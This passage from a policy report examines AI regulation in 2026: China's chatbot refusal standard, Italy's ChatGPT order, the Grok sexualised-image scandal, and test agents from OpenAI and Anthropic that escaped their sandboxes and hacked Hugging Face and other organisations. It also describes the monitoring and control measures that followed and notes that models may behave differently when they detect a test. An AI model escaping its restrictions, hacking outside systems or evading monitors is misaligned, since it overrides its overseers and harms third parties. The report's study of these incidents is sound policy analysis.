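Only the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% rate for answers are in the main text. The other rates are in an appendix marked "for reference", and the standard as a whole is only recommended. Its introduction says it supports filing and testing, so a developer that ignored it would probably struggle to get a service filed. CSET, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

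Suppose Heron's developer wanted to offer it to the Chinese public as a chatbot. Heron answers 930 of 1,000 questions acceptably and refuses 288 of 300 forbidden questions (96%), and both results are high enough. But it also refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer (7%), which is over the limit. A model has to meet every requirement on output, so Heron fails. The developer retrains it to refuse less. It then refuses only 12 of the questions it should answer, but it refuses just 282 of the forbidden ones (94%) and fails again. On the third attempt, it refuses 286 forbidden questions and 14 that it should answer, and passes.

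The two refusal limits are well designed because a developer cannot pass by making a model that refuses everything. Averaging results across risks is a weaker part of the test. A bank of 500 forbidden questions needs only 20 on any one risk, so a random sample of 300 would contain about 12 on that risk. Since the model may answer 15 of the 300 and still pass, it could answer every sampled question on one forbidden subject. That may be tolerable for insults, but even one good answer about a pathogen could be unacceptable.

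Developers also write their own question banks, which lets them choose easier questions. Several of them, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped to draft the standard. But the state does some checking of its own. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment report that specialised teams from the internet regulator audited models, focusing heavily on politically sensitive questions.

### Evidence that models changed

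Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics in 2023 and 2025, usually 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general tendency to refuse or weaker technology cannot explain the whole gap.

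Of the four models, only ChatGLM was based on a version released before the interim measures took effect, and it refused least often. This is consistent with the measures having increased refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might also explain the result. They do not claim to prove that regulation caused the refusals.

There is even less evidence that the numbers in the standard caused the censorship. Pan and Xu tested three of the four Chinese models in 2023, before TC260 issued the first version of the standard. Chinese internet companies had also been censoring search results and chat messages for years under older rules, and would probably have censored their chatbots without a new one. The study is good evidence that state pressure changes models' answers, but it cannot isolate the effect of a pass rate.

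Some of the mitigation caused new problems. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong. The limit on refusing harmless questions should discourage refusals like DeepSeek's.

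Companies also put filters around their models. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues asked five live services 80 sensitive questions, five times each (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). In simplified Chinese, Baidu's filters blocked 61 of the questions at least once, Kimi's 39, DeepSeek's 30, Qwen's 24 and Doubao's five. These figures exclude refusals by the model itself, so Doubao may have declined many more. Filters that checked the user's question worked very consistently, unlike those that checked the answer. Some services sent a nearly complete answer to the user's computer before hiding it.

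A campaign by the internet regulator between April and July 2025 offers more direct evidence of enforcement. According to the official account that Pan and Xu quote, Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and two other companies, 360 and DeepInsight Technology, got better at blocking political and pornographic content. The regulator had an incentive to report success, and no one outside it has confirmed how well the new filters work.

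Apple's experience suggests that the rules can also keep a product off the market. *Apple Intelligence edges closer to China with Alibaba Qwen integration* (Li, 2026) reports that Apple's AI features passed an important regulatory step in July 2026 after a prolonged delay. They were still unavailable in mainland China in October, nearly two years after their launch elsewhere, according to *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (Tate, 2026). Apple was relying on Alibaba's models there, and finding a Chinese partner may explain some of the delay. There is no sign that Apple used the time to make its models safer against severe misuse.

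### Severe misuse and loss of control

None of these tests would have counted Heron's 60 break-ins against it. An assessor could treat instructions for ransomware as "other content prohibited by laws", one of the 31 risks, but the standard does not require any questions about ransomware. The tests of a model's output also don't measure whether it can carry out an attack. Assessors check documents and logs to see whether the company has a way of detecting jailbreaks and similar attacks on the model, but they don't apply a pass rate.

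Tests by other governments suggest that this omission matters. NIST found that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. DeepSeek released that model in 2025, before the national standard took effect, and the American government is not a neutral judge of Chinese competitors. But the British AI Security Institute took part in a 2026 evaluation of Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, and the result was similar. According to CAISI, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive hacking.

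Both results concern the models, not the filters that companies add to their Chinese services. The interim measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they do little about a downloaded copy that someone runs abroad. Even political refusals can depend on the language used. CAISI found that another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

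Some AI companies outside China also do weak safety work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave three companies failing grades: DeepSeek (China), xAI (United States) and Mistral (Europe). China's binding content rules evidently did not earn DeepSeek a better grade than companies that had no such rules.

Chinese authorities have begun to write about severe risks, mostly in documents that developers need not follow. TC260 and a national cybersecurity response centre published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and updated it a year later. It covers weapons of mass destruction, misuse of open-source models and loss of human control, and the update added "prevent loss of control" as a principle. The framework is only guidance, as are TC260's emergency response guidelines of September 2025, which sort incidents into four levels of severity and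 recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

The government's emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for monitoring and prevention. That October, legislators amended the Cybersecurity Law, which is binding, to mention the monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that catastrophic risk has so far entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents. Binding measures in 2026 addressed a different concern, chatbots that imitate human interaction.

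Developers have done little to fill the gap themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that its monitoring platform showed safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

One episode in early 2026 did involve an AI acting in ways its users had not intended. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread rapidly through Chinese technology companies and local governments, and officials warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or production data. Regulators quickly restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies, which protected some users but did not require anyone to make the agent safer.

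### What other governments could copy

The standard's thresholds measure unacceptable data and answers, not dangerous capabilities. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far in seeing them as a sign that Chinese regulators are willing to impose "capability-based" safety standards. A law could still adapt the method, for example by requiring a safeguard to stop 95% of outside testers' requests for help with a pathogen and to block no more than 5% of ordinary biology questions. Each danger would need its own minimum, so that good results on one could not hide failure on another, and somebody other than the developer would have to write the questions.

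China's enforcement would be harder for other countries to copy. Chinese regulators can hold back a service before launch, block foreign competitors and draw on decades of experience in making companies police speech. In the United States, a rule on which political questions a chatbot must refuse would almost certainly violate the First Amendment, though a rule about help with weapons would be more likely to survive a court challenge.

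A bank of test questions is also poorly suited to measuring some dangers. Developers can use one to count how often a model refuses to answer questions about poisons, but to find out whether it would copy itself or evade monitoring, testers have to watch what it does over a long task. A model that detects the test may also behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

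## Orders against named products: ChatGPT in Italy and Grok in 2026

China's rules apply to every public chatbot, so it is hard to tell what any one company would have done without them. An order against a single product makes cause and effect easier to trace, because the order and the company's response have dates. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. Authorities in Europe, Asia and North America acted against Grok in early 2026 over sexualised images of real people, but neither case involved a catastrophic risk.

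### Italy's restriction of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI then had no office in the EU, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. On 30 March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order for OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not explained how it used such data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages.

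OpenAI cut off Italian users within about a day. On 11 April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order, and on 28 April OpenAI restored the service. By then the company had published a fuller account of how it used personal data and added a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. Users in Italy also had to confirm that they were at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent.

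The age check was weak, since a child could click the button. But OpenAI had no other obvious reason to add a button for Italy alone, so the order very probably caused the change. There is weaker evidence that the order also caused OpenAI to introduce a worldwide setting that week that let users keep their conversations out of training, because OpenAI may already have been planning it.

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court ruled that the Garante lacked jurisdiction, but did not clear OpenAI of wrongdoing. EU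 law normally sends cross-border cases to the authority in the country where a company has its main European office, and OpenAI had opened one in Ireland before the Garante imposed the fine.

Italy's restriction interrupted OpenAI's business there for four weeks and led the company to change ChatGPT. The fine came 21 months after the breach, and OpenAI no longer has to pay it. All the changes concerned privacy and users' ages, so none of them made ChatGPT harder to misuse for a cyberattack or a weapon.

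### Grok's images and the official response

xAI makes Grok and owns the social network X, where Grok has an account that replies to users in public. Since at least May 2025, some users had been asking it to undress women in photographs. Requests soared after 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images on X in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and a slightly longer period, and estimated three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children.

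The figure for children is extrapolated from 101 images in a random sample of 20,000, so the true number could easily be a fifth higher or lower. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material. But the group's definition included swimwear, so some of the images may not have met the legal test.

xAI did not explain itself at first. Grok's account posted that it had found "lapses in safeguards", according to Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, but that was a chatbot's reply and not necessarily a company statement. Journalists who wrote to xAI received the message "Legacy Media Lies". On 6 January X's head of product celebrated record engagement without mentioning the images.

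The main events of the following months were:

| Date | Officials | xAI and X |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2026 | French ministers report the images to prosecutors | Grok's account mentions "lapses in safeguards" |
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, gives X until 9 January to explain itself | X says it removes illegal images and suspends the users responsible |
| 8–9 January | Keir Starmer, then British prime minister, asks for "all options" | Grok's account on X makes images only for paying users |
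| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general announces an investigation | X bars Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing |
| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok | |
| 21–23 January | The Philippines and Malaysia restore access; 35 US attorneys general call on xAI to stop the images | xAI promises the Philippines that it will remove certain tools |
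| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | |
| 1–3 February | Indonesia restores access; Britain's data protection regulator opens an investigation; French police search X's Paris office | |
| 19 March | | By this date, Grok's app and website also charge for making images |
| 26 March | An Amsterdam court orders xAI and X to stop the images | |
| 11 June | Canada's privacy commissioner finds that Grok's images broke the law | |
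| November–December | Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico sue | |

### Which pressure led to which restriction

X began charging for images just before Ofcom's deadline. The change applied to X users everywhere and greatly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that Grok's separate app remained free to use. xAI said that charging would help it hold abusers accountable, but anyone willing to pay could still make images on X.

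The restriction of 14 January was stricter because it also covered subscribers. X announced it hours after California's investigation began, according to Storyboard18's *X restricts Grok's image edits after backlash over sexualised AI content*. It came two days after Ofcom opened its investigation and four days after Indonesia blocked the service. Because these events were so close together, the restriction can't be attributed to any single authority.

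X announced two restrictions on Grok, which some news reports treated as one. It barred Grok's account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, apparently worldwide. X also said it would "geoblock" (block by location) the creation of such images in places where they are illegal. Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) described both restrictions as applying only in those places.

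The geoblocking is the better evidence that law mattered. People were angry in many countries, including those where the images were legal, so public anger does not explain why X applied the block by country. When it opened its investigation, Ofcom (2026) noted that the Online Safety Act does not make platforms restrict what people in other countries can see, so British law did not require X to go further.

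Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines kept Grok out until they were satisfied, as Italy had done with ChatGPT. The block lasted five days in the Philippines, 12 in Malaysia and 22 in Indonesia. Malaysia lifted its block after X announced new safeguards, and the Philippines did so after xAI promised to remove the tools. These governments got quick responses, but a promise to remove a tool still needs to be checked.

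Ofcom moved much more slowly after its first week. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and its early demands for information were legally binding. But Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, reports no finding on the Grok images.

In the same investigation, Ofcom also discovered that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed the fault as soon as Ofcom raised it. Few people outside the two organisations could have known about it, so publicity is unlikely to explain the repair. However, the repair was a small change to a website, not to an AI model.

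### What testers found after the restrictions

Conger and colleagues found that after 14 January, Grok's account on X largely ignored requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of people in other revealing clothes. Grok's app and website continued to make sexual images in private.

Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another, often warning it that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) two weeks later. With so few requests, the fall could be due to chance. The reporters did not ask for nudity, so many of the images may have been legal.

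They also tried the same or nearly the same requests on ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which refused them all. So an effective safeguard was possible, and three competitors had one without an order against their products. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

British law covered only part of the remaining weakness. In February Ofcom (2026) said that it could not investigate illegal images made by the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act generally covers what users share with one another or find through a search, not what a chatbot makes for one person in private. xAI had restricted the public account, which the law covered, much more tightly than the private service. This suggests that the law may have influenced xAI, but embarrassment could also explain the difference, since the public images caused most of it.

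A Dutch court banned Grok from making non-consensual nudes (IO+, *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non-consensual nudes*). Offlimits, a group that combats online sexual abuse, had sued because it thought regulators were too slow (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*). It showed the court that Grok could still make such images, including of children (IO+). xAI replied that it had tightened its safeguards in January, that it could not prevent all abuse, and that it should not have to pay for what malicious users did (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images*).

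The judge was not convinced that the January changes had gone far enough. According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order bars Grok from undressing Dutch residents without their explicit consent and from producing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. X may not offer Grok while people can still use it for either purpose. The companies had to tell Offlimits in writing how they had complied. Each day of failing to comply with the order would carry a penalty of €100,000, up to €10 million.

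Offlimits (2026), which was on the winning side, argues that the order effectively applies worldwide because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photograph lives. If this is right, xAI could comply either by checking where every person pictured lives or by removing the feature for everyone, and removal would be much simpler.

The maximum penalty is small compared with xAI's other legal risks. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million when it prepared to sell shares, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Clubic also cites a Wired investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website in June. The images may have been made before the Dutch order, so they do not prove that xAI disobeyed it, but xAI had not removed them. Also in June,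 Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that xAI's changes were still inadequate (Karadeglija, 2026, in *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*).

The EU's Digital Services Act, which was already in force, could have prevented much of the harm. It requires very large platforms to identify and mitigate risks from their services. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, so X had no documented risk from it to reduce. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December 2026. A new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week, and Vergnolle questions whether adding rules is better than enforcing the existing ones.

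### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

xAI had acted faster six months before the image scandal, with no comparable order. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. The company began deleting the posts that day, suspended Grok's text replies, and removed an instruction that had encouraged "politically incorrect" claims. On 12 July it apologised and blamed a software update that had been live for 16 hours. A Turkish court restricted some of Grok's posts on 9 July, but because of insults to President Erdoğan and others, and xAI had already started its repairs.

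Public outcry was evidently enough to make xAI act on Grok's antisemitic posts in July, so the company might also have restricted some of the images in January 2026 without pressure from regulators. But the posts were a malfunction that embarrassed xAI, whereas the image tool drew users to X and xAI then charged for it. Legal pressure probably matters more when a harm is good for business, because the company has less reason to stop it. Two episodes at one company are weak evidence for a general rule, however.

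### How far the lesson extends

Besides regulators, campaigners and three US senators put pressure on xAI in January by urging Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, which would have hurt both products worldwide. X also depends on advertisers, some of whom had left over hateful content in 2023. Nobody outside the company can say how much each of these threats contributed to its changes. Changes limited to certain countries, such as ChatGPT's age button in Italy and X's geoblocking, are the hardest to explain by publicity alone.

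A rarer and graver harm would be harder for a regulator to prevent than the harms in these cases. Grok published its images where anyone could count them, but a model that helped someone plan an attack with a pathogen would probably do so in a private conversation, and officials might not learn of it until after the attack. They would also find it harder to confirm that a fix had worked. Reporters could test Grok's new safeguards within days because the failures were so common, but a year without a biological attack is weak evidence that a safeguard works.

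xAI could also have switched off image editing and left the rest of Grok running. Many dangerous abilities are much harder to separate from useful ones, and downloaded copies of an open-weight model are beyond recall. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, describe a similar problem with deepfakes. The EU's strictest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the harm is on small sites, many of them offshore.

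The most serious limit is timing. Grok had made millions of images before X tightened its rules. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still accessible on 15 January. Some images from deleted posts remained available through direct links. To prevent a harm that could kill thousands of people at once, a regulator would have to act on test results before anyone was harmed. The American export letter of June 2026 shows that officials can act that early, but in that case they already had reports of what Anthropic's models could do.

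## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the White House accord

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 began out of public view, while AI companies were testing their own models' hacking ability. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, left their test environments and got into other organisations' computers. OpenAI and Anthropic began to tighten their controls before any authority told them to, so the incidents are useful evidence of what developers do without a legal order. In late September, six companies promised similar measures in a White House accord.

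### From a warning in May to a break-in in July

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. In many training runs, the agents found ways to reach the internet and one another, although OpenAI had not given them access to either. A team inside the company noticed this in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The people who handled the next sign of trouble, an outage on 4 July, had not heard about it. They repaired the affected system without realising what the agents had been using it for, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests.

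The agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the repairs. Their task was to exploit flaws in software, and some of them searched other companies' systems for the answers. By 12 July they had broken into Hugging Face and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion first and stopped it, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and the next day its staff worked out that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) told the public this on 21 July.

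OpenAI had therefore identified part of the risk about six weeks before the break-in but had not reduced it. Emails seen by The New York Times suggest that staff had given other warnings. According to Duball's summary of the newspaper's story, employees raised security concerns months before the attack, while executives pushed for faster testing that went ahead without adequate checks.

OpenAI also had safeguards that it did not use in the test. It left out the protections it gives to customers because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. It later found that ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. During much of its training, OpenAI was already using a second program to check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not use that program in this test. It estimates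 that the program's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI made it after studying the attack.

The test's design also contributed. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. Agents that could not solve a task rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky ways around it. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

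### Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its records of more than 141,000 hacking tests. It found that three of its models had compromised the systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had missed them for about three months. The models had reached the internet because of a misconfigured test environment at an outside partner, Irregular, and Anthropic had deliberately switched off their safeguards against hacking.

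Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, as SecurityBrief reported. It planned tighter controls on its partners' test environments and wider monitoring of transcripts and network activity. It also planned to have METR review the incidents independently, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Meta disclosed a case in early August. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth by the end of September. By then, three developers with different models and test environments had had the same kind of failure, so the cause was probably not one careless team.

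### Who could have ordered a fix

While the incidents were happening, no authority had a clear power to make these companies contain a model that was still in testing.

California came closest, because its attorney general can sue a developer that does not follow its own safety framework, although SB 53's incident rules did not cover the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's position under that law depends partly on its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published on 28 May, within days of its staff noticing the forbidden internet access. OpenAI (2026) says the document explains how its practices fit Californian and European requirements, while the practices that go beyond the law remain in its older Preparedness Framework. The newer framework covers released models and, "in some cases", internal ones that might get round oversight. Agents that evaded their restrictions seem to fit that description,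 but OpenAI's lawyers could use the words "in some cases" to argue that the framework did not cover them.

Delaware and California may have another way to put pressure on OpenAI. Their attorneys general obtained 20 concessions when they allowed it to become a public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, thinks the most important is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. An attorney general could ask whether the directors did so before July, but a rule about directors' motives does not specify which safeguard a company should install.

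The European Commission gained its enforcement powers three weeks after the attack, and those powers may not cover models in testing. OpenAI's first statement called the main model "pre-release", but a week later the company called it an internal prototype it had never intended to release. That correction could determine whether EU law applies. It also means the voluntary American pre-release review would probably never have included the model.

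Criminal liability was uncertain for another reason. Security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the offence requires knowingly hacking a website, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

Hugging Face could go to court or ask for remedies. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published a technical report in August.

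During tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute reported the incident on 4 August but had no power to make Anthropic change anything.

### What OpenAI did without an order

Developers have strong commercial reasons to keep training, so the steps that slowed OpenAI down are the most informative. By 28 July it had deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible for the attack and stopped researchers from using it. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

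OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework. OpenAI had already promised to halt further development at that level. The pause may therefore have partly fulfilled that promise, although OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra had reached the level.

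OpenAI introduced new rules alongside the pause. Software must now monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools during reinforcement learning or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* also describes stricter isolation of the company's research systems.

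The new controls did not prevent another lapse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused again from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. This wider pause covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model also needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

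Legal pressure probably explains little of OpenAI's first response. The company had announced tighter controls by 21 July, before the Commission's powers began and before California announced its investigation. It is harder to tell whether the threat of legal action prompted the later measures, because by then the company was under investigation and expected more scrutiny.

These pauses are some of the best evidence for voluntary action. They delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, and they contradict the strongest version of the claim that no company can slow down alone. But a two-week pause is much easier to bear than the halt, possibly lasting several years, that Karnofsky feared at Anthropic. OpenAI also chose when and how much to stop and when to resume, and it took the most costly steps only after its models had harmed another company.

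### The accord of 29 September

President Trump met AI executives at the White House on 29 September, while OpenAI's second pause was still in force. He and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Duball calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, since Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the term that way. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

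Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" establish four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that access computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company remediates the problems it finds.
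3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company remediates the problems.

The accord improves on the 2023 text in some respects. It includes training, the stage at which OpenAI's agents first got round their restrictions, and two of its four layers deal with fixing problems, which the 2023 promises barely covered. The second layer also directly addresses OpenAI's failure in May. An internal team assigned to follow up every warning might have connected the forbidden internet access with the outage in July.

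The accord asks less of companies than the Seoul pledge does when a problem persists, because it does not ask them to set thresholds or hold a model back. Heron's outside testers would have satisfied the accord's third layer by showing that the first guard stopped only 80 of every 100 attacks, and the board would then have had to ensure that the developer remediated the fault. But the developer could have raised the figure to 85, called that remediation, and released the model.

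The agents also moved much faster than most boards or auditors could respond, breaking into Hugging Face within about four days of regaining internet access. Only the first layer could have stopped them in time, and only if it included automatic monitoring. The other three layers could help before an incident by finding out that the monitoring was switched off.

The agreement sets no penalty and names no government body to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as companies pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. The signatories did acknowledge that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

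The promises may require little new from some of the companies. OpenAI already had a Safety and Security Committee, and it had invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the July attack two months before the accord. Both published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report. The accord's effect should be easier to see at companies with thinner safety policies, such as Nvidia and xAI.

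### A task force and five deadlines

In October a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government's new Super Intelligence Force responded by telling companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately. This was a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more control over developers.

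The force is a group of senior officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or "inadequate corrective action". One of them, Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. But Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first official meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss any new laws or rules. The officials gave themselves 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. They also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers.

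The six companies met the force on 3 December and agreed dates for carrying out the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
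| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

None of these deadlines had arrived by 6 December, so it is too early to tell whether the companies will meet them. The first two should be easy to check, since that only requires finding out whether each company has an auditor.

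The last item is weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim" to hold the meeting. The sequence is also awkward, because the auditors may start a month before the standards exist. Those standards are internal, so an auditor may be checking each company against its own rules. Auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

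The dates still make the accord more useful than it was in September. At Seoul, a deadline appears to have prompted five companies to publish frameworks within ten days. The task force will know before its 120 days end whether the companies kept to their timetable, and it could recommend something firmer if they did not.

### Bills in Congress

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The objection blocked quick passage but did not kill the bill, and Warner promised to keep trying.

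Cruz was meanwhile negotiating his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, but those talks had also stalled by 29 September. Cruz said that the two parties had not agreed on a text and that his committee could not take up the bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The stalled draft would have gone further than any American law on frontier AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the draft based on a Reuters report, because the negotiators had not published a text. Developers would have owed a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could have challenged the decision in court.

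Other members of Congress have proposed narrower measures, which Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes. They compare with the Senate draft as follows:

| Proposal | What it would do | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan | Make large developers publish safety frameworks; override state laws on AI development for three years | Disclosure |
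| Hawley and Blumenthal | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Finding risks |
| Lieu and Moran | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models; let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown | Reducing risks |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune (draft) | Create a duty of care; let the government block unsafe releases; override state AI laws | Reducing risks |

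A power to block releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release the main model. A shutdown order might have helped, but only if officials had learned of the danger in May or June. A federal law that covers internal testing would therefore need to require developers to report early warnings and give officials the power to act on them.

Disagreement over state law is another obstacle. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposes overriding state rules if the federal standard is too weak. Her caution is reasonable, because a bill that replaced California's law with another duty to publish could leave developers with fewer obligations than they have now. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

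### Lawsuits

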